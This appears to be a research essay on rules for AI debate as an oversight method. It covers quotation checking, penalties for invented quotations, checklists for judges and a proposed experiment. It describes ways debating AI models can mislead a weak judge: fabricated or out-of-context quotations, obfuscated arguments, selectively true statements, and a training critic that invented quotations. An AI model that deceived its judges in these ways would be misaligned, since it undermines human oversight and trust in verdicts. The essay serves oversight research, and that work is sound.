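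If Bob misquotes Alice and the debate is cancelled, his penalty should be at least as large as the penalty for losing. Otherwise, when Alice's answer is right and Bob can expect to lose, he would have an incentive to misquote her.

American school debating already has a similar rule. Under the evidence rules of the National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA), a debater can formally accuse an opponent of distorting a source, citing evidence that does not exist, or skipping text they claim to have read out. The accuser must name the violation, and the judge then stops the round to examine the evidence. If the charge is true, the accused loses; otherwise the accuser does. Debaters can also question evidence informally without this risk, and the judge treats the point like any other argument.

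### Checking quotations by machine

In three sets of experiments on debates about a hidden story, software checked quotations to inform the judge, but a false quotation did not automatically lose the debate. Michael and colleagues highlighted genuine quotations and listed them beside the debate in the order they appeared in the story. Khan and colleagues marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly and unverified otherwise, and told judges to trust only the verified ones. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues gave AI judges the same instruction and added that words in ordinary quotation marks counted as unverified.

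The checks were useful, since an AI judge became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments. Thirteen of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. Stronger debaters also used more verified quotations, perhaps because the researchers had selected those debaters' arguments for how well they persuaded a judge.

But labels may not be enough for a weak judge. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations even when told not to. Software could prevent this by withholding false quotations from the judge.

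All three experiments checked quotations against the story. The van debate requires checking them against the opponent's own speech, which is possible on any subject because the transcript is always available. The check is therefore useful in mathematics or programming, where there is usually no hidden text to quote. However, a match would prove only that Alice wrote something, while a genuine quotation from the story was also evidence about the answer.

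An exact match can still mislead. Suppose Alice had written, "It would be a mistake to say that the time is the same each way." Bob could quote the last seven words, and the software would approve them. Under the NSDA rules, a debater loses for something like this, called a "straw argument", which is wrongly saying that an author endorses a view the author mentioned only to reject it. The rules also forbid leaving words out of the middle of a quotation, unless the original does so, and require debaters who rely on a printed source to have the pages before and after the quoted one available. An AI debate could similarly show the judge the whole sentence and the sentences around it. The judge would need to read carefully but would not need to know anything about average speeds.

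The rule could also apply to judges. Elasky and colleagues describe a judge that relied on a nonexistent special rule for zero. Having to quote the line would have exposed the error, because there was no such line.

### Checklists for judges

Ruling ground by ground is a kind of checklist, like the untested ones that Liu and colleagues proposed. Their experiment suggests that such checks can miss manipulation. Before showing any debate to people, they had an AI model score it against a rubric adapted from a school debating format, and they regenerated debates until both sides passed. Even debates in which one side deliberately used fallacies passed, and the manipulative styles still shifted people's verdicts. The rubric measured a debate's general quality, so a list of specific faults might have caught more.

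The best direct evidence about checklists comes from studies of AI judges that assess reports and answers rather than debates. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares several ways of instructing a judge to decide whether a report is acceptable.

| Instructions to the judge | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 100% | Passed 75% to 100% of those with a missed finding, depending on the judge |
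| Six handwritten checks | 96% to 100% | Caught every flaw |
| Automatically generated checks | 0% to 4% | Not comparable, because the judge rejected nearly everything |

The six handwritten checks worked about equally well as a yes-or-no list, a paragraph or a set of scores. Their content mattered more than their format. Without criteria, the judges overlooked missing findings because no one had told them to look for any. This suggests that a debate judge should have a short list of things to check, but that a bad list can be worse than having no list.

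A list of twenty-two grounds would probably be too long. Suppose a judge wrongly finds each fault in 5% of faultless speeches, and these errors are independent. Then only about 32% of faultless speeches would pass all twenty-two checks, compared with about 86% for a list of three.

Judging each point separately can also be less accurate than judging the whole answer. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), AI judges decided whether reference material supported an answer. On one set of questions, all four judges did 7 to 16 percentage points better when they considered the whole answer than when they divided it into claims. The difference was largest for answers that the material only partly supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into common falsehoods, dividing the answer worked better.

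A fixed list also has to be general. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that criteria written for a particular question work far better than generic ones. For the van question, a good criterion would be whether the answer divides the total distance by the total time. But writing that criterion requires knowing how to solve the problem, and an overseer who knew how would have little need for a debate.

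*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a procedure in which AI advocates argue for or against a claim, supporting each assertion with text quoted from a fixed set of sources. An auditor then decides what each quotation establishes, without seeing who proposed it or which side it was meant to help. A fixed rule turns the accepted findings into a verdict, or the procedure abstains. In one version, an ordinary judge's unconstrained verdict stands whenever the procedure abstains. This would suit AI debate, because a judge could enforce rules about text where they settle a question and use free judgment where they don't. According to the paper, the record of a ruling under the procedure shows why the procedure permits the verdict, but does not prove that the verdict is true.

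### When a good answer is badly defended

A debater with the right answer might lose for misquoting an opponent or leaving an objection unanswered. If the verdict is a training reward, this would penalise a correct answer for a mistake in how it was argued.

Even when judges decide freely, a debater with the right answer can lose by arguing badly. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, and had not responded adequately to the other side in 26%. Michael and colleagues attribute 46% of the errors in their human debates to mistakes by the honest debater. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiments, the judge had to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, because Alice might cite theorems that did not exist. A correct solution could therefore lose because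 it cited a real theorem without proving it.

The noise is also manageable if a broken rule leads to a new debate instead of a verdict. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If a quarter of answerers lose on a technicality, whether or not they are right, those rates fall to 60% and 30%, and the difference that training depends on shrinks from 40 points to 30. Repeating those debates restores the full 40 points but requires about a third more debates.

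This assumes that both kinds of answerer break the rules equally often. If the right answer is usually more complicated, its defenders may break them more often and would then need more attempts to get a verdict. Developers should measure how often each side breaks the rules before relying on the rule.

### Hunting for slips

A debater who can win by finding a technical fault has a reason to look for one instead of discussing the question. Dharmakīrti objected to debaters who sought victory by disgracing their opponents, and the Nyāya list gives such debaters many faults to allege. According to Vācaspati, a speaker who offers a second thesis loses for shifting his thesis, even if he only means to qualify his reason and has not yet said so. If he does say so, he apparently loses for shifting his reason instead.

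Penalizing false charges discourages some of this, but not among debaters who are already losing. Under the NSDA rule, a debater gains by accusing whenever they are more confident in the charge than in winning the round without it, so the threshold is 50% for someone with an even chance of winning and 10% for someone with a 10% chance.

Charges about quotations are less risky because a debater can check the transcript first, but a true charge may be trivial, such as one about a missing comma. The NSDA counts a quotation as distorted only if added or deleted words significantly alter the author's conclusion, as when someone removes the word "not". However, deciding whether a change is significant can require knowledge of the subject. A judge who knows no medicine may not see why changing "no evidence of harm" to "evidence of no harm" matters.

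The best reply is probably to stop rewarding debaters for their opponents' misquotations. School judges need a penalty because they cannot check every quotation before they hear it. In a written AI debate, software can return an inexact quotation to the debater for correction before the judge reads it, so nobody loses over a missing comma and the judge never sees a quotation that has lost its "not". A penalty might still be worthwhile during training for a debater who keeps submitting invented quotations, but the opponent need not gain from it.

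The same approach works for several other grounds in the first row of the table. Software can refuse a speech that changes the answer or leaves out a required part. Designers could therefore prevent many of the faults that a weak judge could reliably punish, so it makes little sense to decide a debate on them.

### Faults that leave no mark on the text

None of these rules would stop an obfuscated argument, because every step of one can be clear and accurately quoted. Quote-or-lose could even make the problem worse. If every charge requires a quotation, a critic who knows that one of Alice's 1,000 claims is false, but not which one, has to guess or stay silent.

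One remedy is to copy the NSDA's distinction between formal and informal challenges. The critic could then say without risk that there must be an error somewhere, and the judge would treat this as an argument instead of a formal charge. This would let an honest critic raise the objection, but a dishonest critic could raise it too.

The limit on fragile arguments that Li and colleagues proposed does more than a rule about quotations, which could supplement it but not replace it. Once everyone has agreed how the sub-claims combine, a judge needs little knowledge of the subject to enforce the limit.

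Another gap is that true statements can mislead the judge. Alice's remark that the distance is the same each way is true, but it makes her bad method look reasonable. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a debater can also obey the rules and support a correct verdict while choosing what else the judge learns.

If a debater's choice of which true statements to make affects the verdict, the opponent has a reason to supply what is missing, as Bob could by mentioning the travel times. If the choice affects only the judge's other beliefs, both debaters may lack a reason to supply what is missing, and adding more grounds of defeat would not help. When an AI model is the judge, the overseer can limit the harm by keeping the verdict and not letting people read the rest of the debate, but this does not protect people who judge debates themselves.

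### An experiment

Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs with a weakened judge offer a good place to test the proposal, because the critic often invented quotations. Researchers could repeat that training under five conditions, using the same problems, debaters and judge:

1. The judge gives a free verdict, and nobody checks quotations.
2. Software labels each quotation as true or false.
3. Software returns false quotations for correction before the judge sees them.
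4. A critic who invents a quotation loses, the answerer receives nothing, and the debate starts again.
5. The judge rules on a short list of faults before giving a verdict.

Comparing the second condition with the third would show whether a weak judge needs protection from false quotations or only a warning. Comparing the third with the fourth would show whether punishment helps beyond prevention. The fifth condition would test a checklist in actual debates.

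The main measure should be how often the answerer's first answers are correct on new problems. Each condition would need about 1,100 problems to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 80% accuracy at the 5% significance level. Each condition would also need several training runs, since a single run might do well or badly by luck.

Researchers should record how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. They should also record how often debaters with right and wrong answers commit each fault, to learn which faults are evidence about whether an answer is right. Finally, they should count how many of the critic's objections concern wording and how many the mathematics, to see whether the rules encourage the critic to look for slips in wording.

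People should also judge a sample of the finished debates, because Carro and colleagues found that people and small AI models respond differently to the same arguments. Some of these debates should contain obfuscated arguments or accurate quotations taken out of context. The rules probably offer little protection against obfuscated arguments, but showing the sentences around a quotation should help when it is taken out of context.

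The proposal would succeed if returning or punishing false quotations led to more accurate answers than labelling them, without making the judge reject more correct answers. It would fail if the critic replaced invented quotations with equally misleading paraphrases and the answers got no better.
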